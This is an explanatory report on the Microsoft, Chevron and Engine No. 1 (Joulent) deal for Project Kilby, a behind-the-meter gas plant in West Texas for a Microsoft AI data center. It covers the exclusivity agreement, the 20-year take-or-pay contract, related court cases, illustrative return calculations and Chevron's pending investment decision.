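# The Microsoft, Chevron and Engine No. 1 power deal for a West Texas AI data center

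## The companies, the site and the course of the deal

Project Kilby is a planned gas-fired power plant in Reeves County, West Texas, that would supply a Microsoft AI data center. Microsoft would buy the power, and Chevron, the second-largest American oil company, would produce it with Joulent, a power developer that the investment firm Engine No. 1 founded and backs. On 1 April 2026, Microsoft, Chevron and Engine No. 1 disclosed an exclusivity agreement, a promise to negotiate only with each other for a set time. On 22 June, Chevron announced that the talks had produced a 20-year power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract under which a customer buys electricity or generating capacity from a plant's owner.

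The contract is signed, but the plant is not yet certain to be built. Chevron said in June that it expected to make its final investment decision (FID), in which a company commits the money to build a project, by the end of 2026. The latest news, as of 5 December 2026, is the 2027 spending plan Chevron published on 2 December. Al-Eqtisadiah's *"شيفرون" ترفع إنفاقها الرأسمالي إلى 19 مليار دولار في 2027* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Arabic, lists Kilby among the ventures the plan will fund and gives 2028 as the expected start of operations. The story does not mention an FID.

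### Power, energy and the meter

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant delivers electricity. A gigawatt-hour is a unit of energy, equal to what a one-gigawatt plant produces in an hour at full output. Kilby's planned capacity is about 2.67 GW. At full output for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would produce about 23,400 gigawatt-hours, but actual output would be lower because machines stop for maintenance and repair.

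Blum (2026), in *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil*, writes that Kilby's output is enough for more than 2 million homes, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts per home on average. The comparison is a fair guide to the plant's size but less useful for understanding the demand the plant must meet, because household demand varies by hour and season while a data center runs day and night.

Microsoft is a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centers for cloud computing and AI. These data centers usually get their power from the public grid. Kilby would instead use co-location, which means building the power plant next to the data center it serves. The plant would also be behind the meter, meaning on the customer's side of any grid connection, so its power would not travel over the public grid. Co-location alone does not guarantee this, because a plant next to a data center could still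 sell its output to the grid. Orrick's *Microsoft Expands Global Data Center Capacity with 2 GW Data Center* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised Microsoft, describes the campus as initially independent of the grid, with a path to connecting later.

Hyperscalers adopted this arrangement because they could not get electricity from the grid as fast as they wanted. Jeff Gustavson, who runs Chevron's New Energies division, told Blum that technology companies used to ask Chevron only about renewable power, which is not its strength. He said that about two years ago their demand outgrew what they thought the grid could carry, worries about household electricity bills grew, and they began to ask about gas. Mike Wirth, Chevron's chief executive, made the same point at an energy conference in Houston in March 2026, saying that a developer cannot "take a big extension cord to the grid" and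 plug in a data center (Blum, 2026, *Microsoft and Chevron enter exclusivity deal on powering West Texas AI data center complex*).

Both men have gas and power to sell, so their word alone is not enough evidence, but state policy also supports their view. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas has temporarily frozen new grid connections for data centers. Blum reported in August that Chevron and Microsoft can still proceed because their plant does not need one. Miami Herald's *Chevron and Microsoft bet big on data centers*, a story from the financial site TheStreet, ranks access to reliable electricity as a tighter constraint on AI building than chips, permits or construction time.

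### What each company wanted

Microsoft wanted a large block of power quickly. The campus will add 2 GW to its worldwide data center capacity (the 2.67 GW figure is for the power plant). Orrick calls this one of the largest single additions in the company's history. Microsoft had already sold much of what such capacity would produce. According to the Miami Herald story, revenue from its Azure cloud business was growing at 40% a year, and the company had booked $627 billion of commercial revenue that it had not yet recognized, which usually means services it still had to deliver. A delay in opening the data center would therefore delay revenue, which helps to explain why Microsoft would sign for 20 years of gas power after relaxing, though not dropping, its climate goals.

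Chevron had plenty of gas but almost no history of selling electricity. It produces the equivalent of more than 1 million barrels of oil a day in the Permian Basin, the oil and gas region that covers much of West Texas. But Chevron and its larger rival ExxonMobil had historically kept out of the power business, Blum noted in April, except where Chevron generated power for some of its own operations overseas. Chevron hoped to gain a customer close to its wells, and in the June announcement it said it expected Kilby's cash flow to be independent of oil and gas price cycles. Chevron also expects its Permian output, the main source of its growth over the past decade, to level off in the next few years, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. Gustavson describes Kilby as the first of several such projects.

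Engine No. 1, which is helping to build one of the country's largest gas plants for a single customer, is the least obvious member of the group. The firm became known in 2021, when it held a tiny stake in ExxonMobil and persuaded other shareholders to put three of its candidates on the board. It had argued that ExxonMobil spent its capital badly and had no credible plan for a shift away from fossil fuels.

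Engine No. 1 is taking part through Joulent, a company that launched publicly on 22 June 2026, the day Chevron announced the Microsoft contract. Joulent said in its launch release that Engine No. 1 had spent three years developing it with the turbine manufacturer GE Vernova. Chris James is founder and chief executive of both Engine No. 1 and Joulent. Kilby is Joulent's first project. EnergyCapital HTX, a Houston business news site, reports that National Grid Ventures, part of the British grid company National Grid, has since invested $1.75 billion in Joulent for a minority stake.

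Several other companies have smaller roles. GE Vernova is to supply the large turbines, and Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines is to supply the smaller ones. Texas Pacific Land, a big West Texas landowner, is contributing land and water services alongside Chevron's land and gas.

### Who owns the plant

The data center is on Microsoft's side of the deal. The power plant belongs to Energy Forge One LLC, which signed the contract with Microsoft. Accounts differ on who owns Energy Forge One. Chevron called it a wholly owned subsidiary on 22 June, and Orrick did the same on 2 July. After the summer, EnergyCapital HTX described it as a 50/50 joint venture between Chevron and Joulent.

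Both descriptions may have been right when they appeared. The Miami Herald story of 23 June says that Engine No. 1 had an option to own half of the project and provide half of the capital. By August, Blum was describing a joint venture partnership with Joulent. Engine No. 1 most likely used its option, through Joulent, after the contract was signed, although none of these accounts reports this.

Chevron's budgets lend this reading some support. In its plan for 2026, Chevron (2025) expected to count most spending on its power business under its American oil and gas production. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the plan for 2027 puts money for the New Energies division, which includes Kilby, under affiliates. Chevron uses that heading for jointly owned ventures such as Chevron Phillips Chemical, and a wholly owned subsidiary would not normally appear there. If the ownership is now split equally, Joulent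 has to find as much money for the plant as Chevron does.

### The site near Pecos

The site covers more than 2,000 acres, or just over three square miles, near Pecos in Reeves County. Blum describes the county as barren and arid, with about 4,000 households in 2,600 square miles. The plant could power 2 million homes, some 500 times the number of households in the county. The project is named after Jack Kilby, the Texas Instruments engineer who invented the integrated circuit.

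Part of the region's appeal is that it has plenty of gas and land but very little demand for power. Gustavson told Blum that West Texas was always the place Chevron would want to try first. He also cited the deregulated power market, a state where it is "a little easier to get things done", and local stakeholders whom Chevron already knew. The gas matters most, because oil wells in the Permian produce more of it than the local pipelines can reliably carry away.

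### From the 2025 partnership to the 2027 budget

Chevron had partners and turbines well before it had a customer. On 28 January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Chevron, Engine No. 1 and GE Vernova would build gas plants linked to data centers. The timing was awkward because a new chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek had just driven down the shares of large American technology companies and some energy companies. Chevron said the partners planned to build up to 4 GW of capacity and have the first plants in service by the end of 2027.

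The partners had reserved seven of GE Vernova's large 7HA gas turbines for this. According to the trade magazine Fuels & Lubes, they held them under a slot reservation agreement, which secured a place in the manufacturer's production queue. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reported that deliveries would start in late 2026 and that the plants would serve the Southeast, Midwest and West. On 31 January Wirth told analysts that Chevron was selecting sites, working on engineering and talking to possible customers. The early reservation proved valuable later, when the queues for turbines grew long.

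In November 2025 Chevron chose West Texas for the first plant. It then negotiated for months with several possible hyperscaler customers before settling on Microsoft. The companies announced the exclusivity agreement in a joint statement on 1 April 2026 and said they had not finalized any commercial terms. The Miami Herald dates the agreement to late March, so the companies may have signed it some days before they announced it.

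The PPA followed less than three months later. The plan Chevron announced in June differed in several ways from the one Blum had reported in April.

| | 1 April 2026 | 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Exclusivity agreement | 20-year PPA |
| Capacity | 2.5 GW, scalable to 5 GW | About 2.67 GW, built in phases |
| First power | As early as late 2027 | 2028 |
| Equipment | Seven GE Vernova turbines on order | Mostly large GE Vernova turbines, the rest from Solar Turbines |

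The capacity increase is small, about 7%, and the change of date matters more. Late 2027 had been the target since January 2025, when the partners were discussing up to 4 GW. By June 2026, they planned a smaller plant that would start in 2028. Blum reported in August that the plant would ramp up through 2031, so Microsoft would wait about three years after first power for the full 2.67 GW. The June announcement also dropped the 5 GW figure and mentioned only expansion over time.

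After June, Chevron began to talk publicly about what might follow. On the earnings call of 31 July, Wirth said that the Permian could "one hundred percent" grow, and Blum took this as a willingness to produce more gas if it led to more projects like Kilby. Chevron held its next earnings call on 30 October. Mishra (2026), in *Chevron reports net income of $9.9bn in Q3 2026*, gives a profit of $9.92 billion for the quarter, nearly three times the $3.54 billion of a year earlier. War between the United States and Iran had pushed up the price of crude oil. Chevron's profits can also fall steeply, and a 20-year power contract would slightly reduce that risk.

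Chevron's spending plan of 2 December shifts money away from American oil and gas. Offshore Engineer's *Chevron to Step Up Overseas Oil and Gas Spending in 2027* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the total at up to $19.5 billion. This includes up to $10.5 billion for production projects abroad and about $7 billion for American ones, $2 billion less than in 2026. Spending on affiliates is to rise by 73% to about $2.6 billion, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, with about 20% of it for Venezuela and 25% for chemicals. The remaining $1.4 billion or so has to cover the Tengiz oil field in Kazakhstan and the New Energies division. People familiar with the deal have put the cost of Kilby's first phase at roughly $7 billion, so even a half share, about $3.5 billion, would far exceed that remainder. Most of the spending would have to fall in other years or be financed by lenders.

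## What the exclusivity agreement bound the companies to do

An exclusivity agreement restricts whom companies may negotiate with but does not oblige them to conclude a deal. When Microsoft, Chevron and Engine No. 1 disclosed theirs, nothing obliged Chevron to build the planned plant or Microsoft to buy power from it.

### The joint statement and the figures around it

The three companies made their joint statement on Tuesday 31 March 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Chevron and Engine No. 1 sign exclusive deal for power supply* (2026). The 1 April date comes from Fortune's story, published the next day. The companies said they had signed an exclusivity agreement for a proposed "electricity offtake arrangement" (a customer's purchase of a plant's output) and the power plant behind it. They said they had not finalized any commercial terms and that "there is no definitive agreement at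 this time". A definitive agreement is the final signed contract that obliges the parties to carry out a deal. In the rest of the statement, which Blum quoted, they recommended building power plants beside data centers to avoid straining regional grids.

The companies gave no price, capacity, cost or start date. The figures in the coverage came from elsewhere, and Microsoft had not accepted any of them as terms. *Microsoft in Talks With Chevron, Engine No. 1 Over $7 Billion Texas* (Carnevali and Crowley, 2026), a Bloomberg report, cited people familiar with the talks who put the cost at about $7 billion and the initial capacity at 2.5 GW. Chevron had already told investors on 12 November 2025 that it expected 2.5 GW in West Texas, expandable to 5 GW. Unnamed people were the only source for the cost, and Chevron had still not published an estimate when the Miami Herald story appeared in June.

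Estimates of how many homes 2.5 GW could power also differed. Blum wrote nearly 2 million, while Carnevali and Crowley wrote 625,000, using the Texas grid operator's ratio. Their figure works out to 4 kilowatts per home, closer to demand on a hot afternoon than to average use.

None of the three companies has published the agreement, so its length, governing law and any penalty for breaking it are unknown. Chevron (2026) listed it as a milestone in its first-quarter results without giving terms. American securities rules require a listed company to report a definitive agreement promptly if it is material and outside the ordinary course of business. A promise to negotiate with one customer would hardly be material to Chevron, whose market value Blum put at about $370 billion in August.

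It is also unclear whether the exclusivity promise bound both sides. Chevron and Engine No. 1 could easily promise not to offer this plant's output to anyone else. Microsoft buys power in many places and could hardly stop talking to every other supplier, so any promise it made probably covered only this campus.

In November, *Chevron selects West Texas for first AI data center power project* (Crowley, 2025) reported that Chevron was negotiating exclusively with a data center customer it did not name. Gustavson told investors the same day that many other customers were approaching the company but that "we're focused on this one customer". The customer was probably Microsoft, since the site and planned capacity match. If so, the two companies had been negotiating exclusively for at least four and a half months before they said so, and Chevron had done most of its talking to rival hyperscalers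 before November. The agreement they disclosed in March may have renewed an earlier promise or put an informal one into writing.

### Other agreements that come before a contract

Companies sign several kinds of documents before a large contract, and news stories often call all of them deals. Courts look at a document's wording more than its title, so the table below shows only what each kind usually involves.

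| Document | What the parties owe | What a breach usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Little beyond confidentiality; the document records shared aims | Reputation, and damages only if a clause is binding |
| Letter of intent | No duty to complete the deal it outlines, but often binding clauses on secrecy, exclusivity or good faith | Nothing for dropping the deal; damages for breaking a binding clause |
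| Exclusivity agreement | No negotiation with rivals for a set time | A court order to stop, or the other side's wasted costs; rarely the profit on the lost deal |
| Option | The grantor must complete the deal on agreed terms if the holder asks; the holder usually pays a fee and may decline | The value of the deal, or a court order to complete it |
| Power purchase agreement | The seller must supply power or capacity, and the buyer must pay for it, usually for many years | Damages or payments that the contract sets, potentially very large |

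Chevron's business has examples of several of these. On the July earnings call, chief financial officer Eimear Bonner counted memoranda of understanding in the Mediterranean, Africa and the Middle East among the company's future opportunities. These memoranda give Chevron a way into talks with governments and partners, but it may never drill a well under some of them. Engine No. 1 had an option to take half of Project Kilby. It could decide alone whether to use the option, and if it did, Chevron would have to accept it as an equal partner.

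The exclusivity agreement Microsoft had in March barred the sellers from offering the power to anyone else until the exclusivity period ended. This was weaker than an option on the plant's output, which would have let Microsoft demand the power at an agreed price.

That limited promise is still enforceable. In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many American corporate disputes, temporarily ordered the real estate company Rubicon to honor the exclusivity clause in its letter of intent with Global Asset Capital, even though most of the letter was non-binding. Such an order can be worth more than money to a buyer that needs one particular asset, because it stops the seller from signing with a rival during the exclusivity period.

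### Why each side would sign

Exclusivity was a greater burden on Chevron and Engine No. 1 than on Microsoft, because they had to hold scarce equipment for one customer. Gustavson said in November that they had dedicated five of their seven large gas turbines to the West Texas project and were looking at uses for the other two. According to Carnevali and Crowley, new buyers had to wait years for such turbines, so other data center developers would have wanted the five. The sellers were also reserving a site that Chevron considered the most competitive in the world for such a project.

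The companies kept spending while they waited for a contract, and each step they took made it more expensive for the talks to fail. In Chevron's *2026 1Q Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held on 1 May, Wirth said the company had already applied for an air permit, secured smaller generators for the early phase, hired an engineering and construction contractor and agreed terms with a water provider.

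In return, the sellers got the full attention of a customer whose contract could make it possible to finance the plant. Chevron had told investors that it would invest only if it had a long-term purchase contract with competitive returns, and that it expected to raise some of the money through loans to the project itself. Lenders to a plant with one customer and no grid connection depend on that customer's ability to pay for decades. Wirth called Microsoft a high-quality customer and noted that it was already Chevron's main cloud provider.

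Microsoft, by contrast, needed protection because much of its early engineering work would be useless if the turbines went to Amazon or Alphabet halfway through. A plant that serves a single campus has to match that campus in size, layout and timetable, so the two sides must do months of engineering before they can write a contract. Microsoft was also in a hurry, with plans to double its data center footprint within two years. After the June contract, an executive on the Engine No. 1 side of the venture told the energy news service Argus that the early purchase of turbines and high-voltage equipment was "critical" to landing the deal.

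Exclusivity also affects the price, because the seller cannot use a rival's offer to raise it until the agreement expires. The agreement's unknown length is therefore its most important missing term. Chevron does not seem to have felt at a disadvantage. Gustavson said in November that demand was strong enough for the company to "almost require" annual percentage returns in the mid-teens. On 1 May, a month after the joint statement, the price was still open, as Wirth said it looked possible to satisfy both Microsoft's expectations on power prices and Chevron's on returns.

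### Two court cases about failed talks

Energy Transfer v. Enterprise Products, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in January 2020, concerned two pipeline companies that had worked together without a final contract. In 2011 they explored a joint pipeline to carry crude oil from Cushing, Oklahoma, to the Gulf Coast. They signed a confidentiality agreement, a letter with a non-binding term sheet, and an agreement to share engineering costs. The letter stated that neither company owed the other anything on the transaction until both boards had approved it and the companies had signed definitive agreements. Even so, they formed a joint team and presented the pipeline to customers as a joint venture. Too few oil shippers signed up, and Enterprise withdrew and pursued a rival pipeline with Enbridge.

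Energy Transfer sued, arguing that the two companies had become partners by acting like partners. Under Texas law, people can form a partnership without meaning to. A jury agreed with Energy Transfer, and the trial court awarded it about $535 million, including interest. An appeals court overturned the award, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld that decision. It held that companies can agree in advance on conditions that must be met before any partnership exists. These two had set such conditions, never met them, and did not waive them by working together.

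A similar clause in the West Texas agreement would have made it very hard for any of the three companies to claim that months of cooperation had created a binding deal. The public statement that no definitive agreement existed suggests that their lawyers had this risk in mind, but a court would look to the signed text. The case fits Chevron and Engine No. 1 better than Microsoft, which was a prospective customer. Chevron and Engine No. 1 had been developing power projects together since January 2025, so either could have tried to claim a partnership if the other had left and built the plant with someone else.

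The Delaware case, SIGA v. PharmAthene, had the opposite outcome. SIGA owned an experimental smallpox drug and was short of money in 2005 and 2006. It discussed a license and then a merger with PharmAthene, another drug developer, which lent SIGA $3 million. The two had drawn up a license term sheet, marked non-binding, with about $6 million in upfront and deferred fees. But their loan and merger agreements required them to negotiate a license in good faith, in line with that term sheet, if the merger failed. The merger failed after the drug's prospects had improved sharply. SIGA then asked for $100 million upfront, much higher royalties and half of the remaining profits.

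The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that SIGA had broken its promise to negotiate in good faith. It also held that PharmAthene could recover the profit it expected from the license if the two companies would have reached an agreement had SIGA negotiated in good faith. The trial court found that they would have, and awarded $113 million in damages, or about $195 million with interest and costs. The Supreme Court upheld that judgment in December 2015, after SIGA had filed for bankruptcy protection.

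SIGA lost because it had promised to follow a particular set of terms and then demanded very different ones, not because it bargained hard. The same result in West Texas would require a similar promise and a term sheet detailed enough to show what contract the companies would have signed. Their statement that they had finalized no commercial terms does not rule out a draft, but Wirth's remarks in May suggest that they had not settled the price, the central term. Without a price, a court would struggle to calculate the lost profit.

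The governing law matters as much. In Fischer v. CTMI (2016), the Texas Supreme Court wrote that agreements to negotiate toward a future contract are not legally enforceable. Under Texas law, then, if the companies had failed to agree on price, they would probably have owed each other nothing beyond any costs they had agreed to share. Under Delaware law, a company that acted in bad faith could have owed the other side the profit on a 20-year contract if the agreement had a good-faith clause and a detailed term sheet.

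The size of such a claim would also have depended on which company left. If Microsoft had left, Chevron could have offered the plant to the other customers it said were waiting and reduced its loss. If Chevron had left, Microsoft would have found it much harder to replace more than 2 GW on the same timetable.

If Chevron had sold to a rival during the exclusive period, Microsoft would have had a simpler case. It would have had to prove only that Chevron had broken its promise, not that a contract was close. Microsoft could have asked a court to stop the sale or tried to recover its wasted engineering and legal costs.

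### What a reader could have inferred in April

In April, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the project had a serious customer and that the sellers had stopped offering its power to others. The turbine orders and permit application made the project more substantial than an announcement alone. It was reasonable to expect a contract, but the exclusivity agreement did not guarantee one. The Reuters headline referred to an "exclusive deal for power supply", which suggested that Microsoft had already secured the electricity. Bloomberg's headline, which said Microsoft was "in talks", was more accurate.

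The project was already running late when the companies issued the joint statement. In November, Chevron had planned to make its investment decision early in 2026, once it had a customer under contract. The statement came on the last day of the first quarter, and Chevron still had no contract. The delay was a reason to doubt the 2027 start date, which Chevron moved to 2028 in June.

The 2.5 GW figure from the April coverage proved nearly right in June, while the 5 GW figure was less accurate. Nobody outside the talks could have known the price or how much of the risk Microsoft would accept. In Chevron's *2026 2Q Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Gustavson described the result as a 20-year take-or-pay contract, under which Microsoft pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it. Microsoft, which had earlier made a promise about negotiations, was now committed to pay, but Chevron had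 not yet made its final decision to build.

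## The 20-year power contract and Chevron's decision to invest

Microsoft took little financial risk by signing the June contract before Chevron had decided to build the plant, because the buyer under a PPA normally pays nothing until the plant can deliver power. If Chevron drops Kilby, Microsoft will lose its power supply but will probably owe nothing for it.

### The published terms

In Chevron's *2026 2Q Earnings Conference Call Edited Transcript* (2026), Gustavson says the 20-year take-or-pay contract is for 2.67 GW of firm capacity, which is the output a supplier commits to have available at all times. A plant's firm capacity is lower than the combined rating of its machines because some of them will be out of service at any time. In its June announcement, Chevron mentioned only "approximately 2.67 gigawatts of capacity", which could mean either firm capacity or the combined rating.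 If Gustavson used "firm" in its strict sense, Chevron has to install more than 2.67 GW of generators to meet the contract.

Chevron also expects a return in the "mid-teens", or roughly 15% a year on the money invested. There is no sign that Microsoft has guaranteed this return. The contract may settle most of the plant's revenue, but the return also depends on what the plant costs to build and run. On the July call, Bernstein analyst Bob Brackett suggested that the target covered only the power plant and its take-or-pay contract, and asked whether Chevron's nearby land and wells could add value. Gustavson did not dispute Brackett's description of the target, and answered his question by talking about a larger plant.

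The commitment covers only 2.67 GW, and nobody has yet agreed to that larger plant. Blum writes that the deal has room to grow with solar power and batteries, but Gustavson said Chevron had not negotiated any expansion with Microsoft.

The lead partner on the deal at McGuireWoods, the law firm that advised Chevron, said the contract contained "novel concepts" and had to meet "stringent performance standards demanded by Microsoft". The firm has an interest in calling its own work novel. Performance standards of this kind usually set how much of the time the plant must be available and how steady its voltage and frequency must be, and the buyer typically pays less when the seller misses them. So although the take-or-pay terms require Microsoft to pay for capacity it chooses not to use, it probably does not have to pay for capacity that Chevron fails to provide.

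Chevron gave no price for the power in June or July. It also did not say who bears the cost of the gas, what it owes if the plant is late, or when either side may end the contract. Quarterly filings seldom include such details, because companies usually report long-term purchase commitments as totals and may redact some sensitive terms in the contracts they file.

Chevron and McGuireWoods both name the parent company, Microsoft Corp., as the buyer, so the seller could apparently claim against all of Microsoft's assets if it were not paid. The seller, Energy Forge One LLC, may own little besides the plant. If it broke the contract, Microsoft could normally claim only against Energy Forge One, unless Chevron or Joulent had guaranteed its obligations. Large buyers usually insist on such a guarantee, but Chevron has not mentioned one.

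### Take-or-pay and other ways to buy power

Take-or-pay contracts became common in the natural gas industry, where producers wanted a dependable income before they paid for wells and pipelines. The buyer promised to pay for a minimum quantity each year. If it took less, it could often collect the rest of the gas it had paid for in a later year.

Electricity buyers rarely get that second chance, since a power plant cannot save this year's unused output for next year. Sellers of power from gas plants therefore often charge a fixed monthly fee for each kilowatt of capacity the plant keeps available, plus a smaller charge for each megawatt-hour the buyer uses. Gustavson's reference to firm capacity suggests that Kilby's contract works this way. A take-or-pay contract can also set its minimum below the full quantity, and Chevron has not said whether Microsoft must pay for all 2.67 GW.

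Under a pay-for-output contract, the buyer pays only for the megawatt-hours the plant delivers. Many wind and solar farms sell their power this way, and their buyers usually have to take however much the weather allows the farms to generate. A gas plant can reduce its output when the customer needs less, so its owner would lose income every time demand fell, which would be a serious risk for a plant with a single customer.

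Under a financial or "virtual" PPA, the plant sells its power into the grid at the market price, and the buyer and the plant's owner settle the difference between that price and a fixed one. The buyer receives no electricity through the contract. If the fixed price is $50 per megawatt-hour, the buyer pays the owner $10 when the market price is $40, and the owner pays the buyer $20 when it is $70. Technology companies have signed many of these contracts with wind and solar farms far from their data centers. Kilby could not use one at the start, because it will have no grid connection through which to sell.

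In a tolling agreement, the customer provides the fuel at its own expense and pays the plant's owner a fee to turn it into electricity. The owner promises to keep the plant available and to burn no more than an agreed amount of gas per megawatt-hour. A tolling agreement can also be take-or-pay, since the customer usually owes the fee whether or not it runs the plant. Gustavson's description therefore does not rule out tolling at Kilby. Chevron could sell gas to Microsoft at the market price and charge separately for the use of the plant.

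| Contract | What the buyer pays for | If the buyer needs half the power | If gas triples in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay | An agreed quantity of energy or capacity | It still pays for the agreed quantity | Depends on the price formula |
| Pay-for-output | Each megawatt-hour delivered | It pays about half, unless there is a minimum | The seller bears it, unless the price follows gas |
| Virtual PPA | The gap between a fixed price and the market price | No effect, because the plant sells to the grid | The seller bears most of it |
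| Tolling agreement | The use of the plant, plus the gas | It pays the full fee but buys less gas | The buyer bears it |

### An illustration of a 15% return

Chevron's target return and the reported cost of the plant allow a rough calculation of how much Microsoft might have to pay. The result is an illustration, not an estimate of the contract price. Suppose the plant costs $7 billion, its owners spend the money all at once, and Microsoft then makes 20 equal payments, one at the end of each year. The payment that gives the owners their money back with a yearly return on top is:

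annual payment = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here C is the cost, r is the yearly return and n is the number of payments. For $7 billion, 15% and 20 years, the payment is about $1.12 billion a year. The payments total about $22.4 billion, more than three times the original cost, because the owners earn 15% a year on money they get back slowly.

A fee of $1.12 billion a year for 2.67 million kilowatts is about $35 per kilowatt-month, the usual unit for capacity fees. If the data center used the full 2.67 GW all year, it would receive about 23.4 million megawatt-hours, and the fee would come to about $48 per megawatt-hour. At 70% use, it would receive about 16.4 million megawatt-hours, and the fee would come to about $68 per megawatt-hour.

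Small changes in the assumptions affect these figures substantially. The last row of the table assumes that lenders provide 60% of the money at 7% interest over 20 years and only the owners' 40% has to earn 15%.

| Assumption | Payment per year | Per kilowatt-month | Per megawatt-hour at full use | Per megawatt-hour at 70% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion at 15% | $1.12 billion | $35 | $48 | $68 |
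| $7 billion at 13% | $1.00 billion | $31 | $43 | $61 |
| $7 billion at 17% | $1.24 billion | $39 | $53 | $76 |
| $7.5 billion at 15% | $1.20 billion | $37 | $51 | $73 |
| $7 billion, 60% borrowed at 7% | $0.84 billion | $26 | $36 | $52 |

Borrowing makes the largest difference to the payments Chevron needs from Microsoft. Chevron has not said whether its 15% target applies to the plant's whole cost or only to the part the owners pay for themselves. If it applies only to the owners' part, Microsoft's payments could be about a quarter lower and Chevron would still reach the target.

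The $7 billion figure is also unconfirmed, and it was for the earlier 2.5 GW plan. At the same cost per kilowatt, a 2.67 GW plant would come to about $7.5 billion, as shown in the fourth row.

The calculation also leaves out fuel, the largest omitted cost, as well as operation, maintenance and the owners' taxes. Microsoft would pay for all of these, either separately or through a higher fee. The owners will also spend much of the money during construction, before the first payment arrives, and each year of waiting raises the annual payment they need by 15%, or about $168 million. If the fee rose by 2% a year with inflation, the first payment could be about $1 billion and the later ones higher.

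### How the contract might work under strain

The consequences of low demand or expensive gas depend mainly on how Microsoft pays. Any of the four kinds of contract can also include separate clauses that determine what happens if the plant is late or a party leaves the contract early.

#### Microsoft uses half the power

In the illustration, Microsoft would still pay $1.12 billion a year, and the fee per megawatt-hour would double to about $96. If Microsoft pays for the fuel it uses, it would save some money on fuel.

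Kilby's surplus power would have no other customer at first because the plant would not be connected to the grid, although Orrick's notice mentions a path to a connection later. It is unknown whether Microsoft would then be allowed to resell the power, or who would keep the proceeds.

The most likely reason for using half the power is that the campus is not finished. In contracts of this kind, the buyer usually starts paying the fee once the seller has shown in a test that the capacity works, even if the buyer has no equipment ready to use it. Building in phases reduces Microsoft's risk of paying for power it cannot yet use. Blum reports that the plant will not reach full output until 2031. The fee probably rises in steps as each group of turbines enters service, but Chevron has not published them.

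#### The plant is a year late

A buyer normally owes no capacity fee for a plant that is not running. After a grace period, the seller usually pays a fixed sum for each day of delay, up to a limit. If the delay lasts long enough, the buyer can usually cancel. Storms, wars and other events outside the seller's control often extend the deadline.

Even without penalties, the owners' return would fall from 15% to about 13% if they had already spent the $7 billion and every payment arrived a year late. They would try to recover some of the loss from the builders and turbine suppliers, whose contracts usually require payments for delays.

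Microsoft could lose more than any such payment would cover, since it would have a data center without power. It could rent temporary generators, but finding enough for a campus this size would be hard. Chevron expects first power in 2028, but it has not said whether 2028 is also the deadline in the contract. Companies often promise customers a later date than they give investors.

#### Gas triples in price

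Gustavson said Kilby's cash flow would be independent of commodity prices. If that is right, either Microsoft pays the market price of the gas, or the plant buys gas at a price that does not follow the market. Selling power at a fixed price while buying gas at the market price would expose the owners' cash flow to changes in gas prices.

Under the first arrangement, Microsoft would pay three times as much for fuel, and its capacity fee would stay the same. Under the second, Microsoft would be protected from the increase, and Chevron's gas business would give up the chance to sell at the higher price. Chevron's statement about cash flow would be true of the plant in both cases, but in the second the company as a whole would miss out on a gain.

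A fixed power price with market-priced gas is even less likely because Joulent has no wells. Chevron could tolerate a loss at the plant if its wells were earning more from the same gas, but Joulent would have nothing to offset its half of the loss, so it would have had good reason to refuse. This is an inference from the partners' interests, and the contract may well split the risk, for example with a fixed gas price for some years and a market price after that.

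#### Microsoft wants to leave in year eight

Buyers in long-term power contracts rarely have the right to leave just because their plans have changed. A buyer that leaves anyway usually owes a termination payment, often equal to the value of the remaining payments minus what the seller can earn from the plant elsewhere.

At the end of year eight in the illustration, Microsoft would have 12 payments left, totaling $13.4 billion. The owners would not have received that money until later, so the contract would probably reduce it to a present value. Discounted at 15% a year, the payments are worth about $6.1 billion, so Microsoft would still owe the equivalent of 87% of the plant's original cost.

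The figure is so high because the early payments are almost entirely return. In the first year, the 15% return on $7 billion is $1.05 billion, so only about $68 million of the $1.12 billion payment goes toward the cost of the plant. The discount rate in the termination clause would also matter, since at 7% the 12 remaining payments would be worth about $8.9 billion.

The seller normally has to reduce its claim by whatever it can earn from another customer. A desert plant with no grid connection would have few other customers for its power, although its turbines might have a good resale value. Microsoft's best way out would probably be to transfer the campus and the contract to another data center company, which usually requires the seller's consent. Microsoft might also be able to leave without paying if the plant repeatedly missed the performance standards.

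Contracts like this do not always survive a large change in the market. In the 1980s, American gas pipeline companies owed producers billions of dollars for expensive gas they had promised to buy and could no longer sell. They renegotiated many of the contracts and settled most claims for a fraction of what the producers were owed. Microsoft is far richer than those companies were, so it could less easily argue that it could not pay. But if AI demand fell sharply, Microsoft might still ask for new terms, and Chevron might accept them to keep its only customer at the site.

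### The final investment decision

In a final investment decision (FID), a company's senior executives, and usually its board for large projects, approve the full budget and allow staff to sign the main construction contracts. Until then, the company limits its spending to items such as design, permits and equipment deposits, so that it can still withdraw at a tolerable cost. If it withdrew afterwards, it would also have to compensate its contractors.

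The power purchase agreement (PPA) had to come first because it provides nearly all of the plant's income. A PPA signed at this stage normally lists conditions that the seller must meet by a certain date, such as obtaining permits and loans. If the seller fails to meet them, the contract can lapse, and the seller sometimes loses a deposit. In June, Chevron made its final investment decision "subject to the completion of other necessary conditions", which suggests that it could still withdraw. It is unknown what Chevron would owe Microsoft if it simply changed its mind.

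Chevron did not list the conditions, but Gustavson named two pieces of unfinished work on the July call, the first of which was permitting. Chevron had applied for an air permit by May, and a large gas plant generally needs one before its main construction can start.

The other was the engineering, procurement and construction work, which covers detailed design, buying equipment and building the plant. Wirth had said in May that Chevron had hired a contractor, but a company can hire a contractor for design work months before the two agree on a price for the whole job. Chevron needs a reliable price to know its return. In the illustration, a 20% cost overrun with no change in Microsoft's payments would reduce the return from 15% to about 12%.

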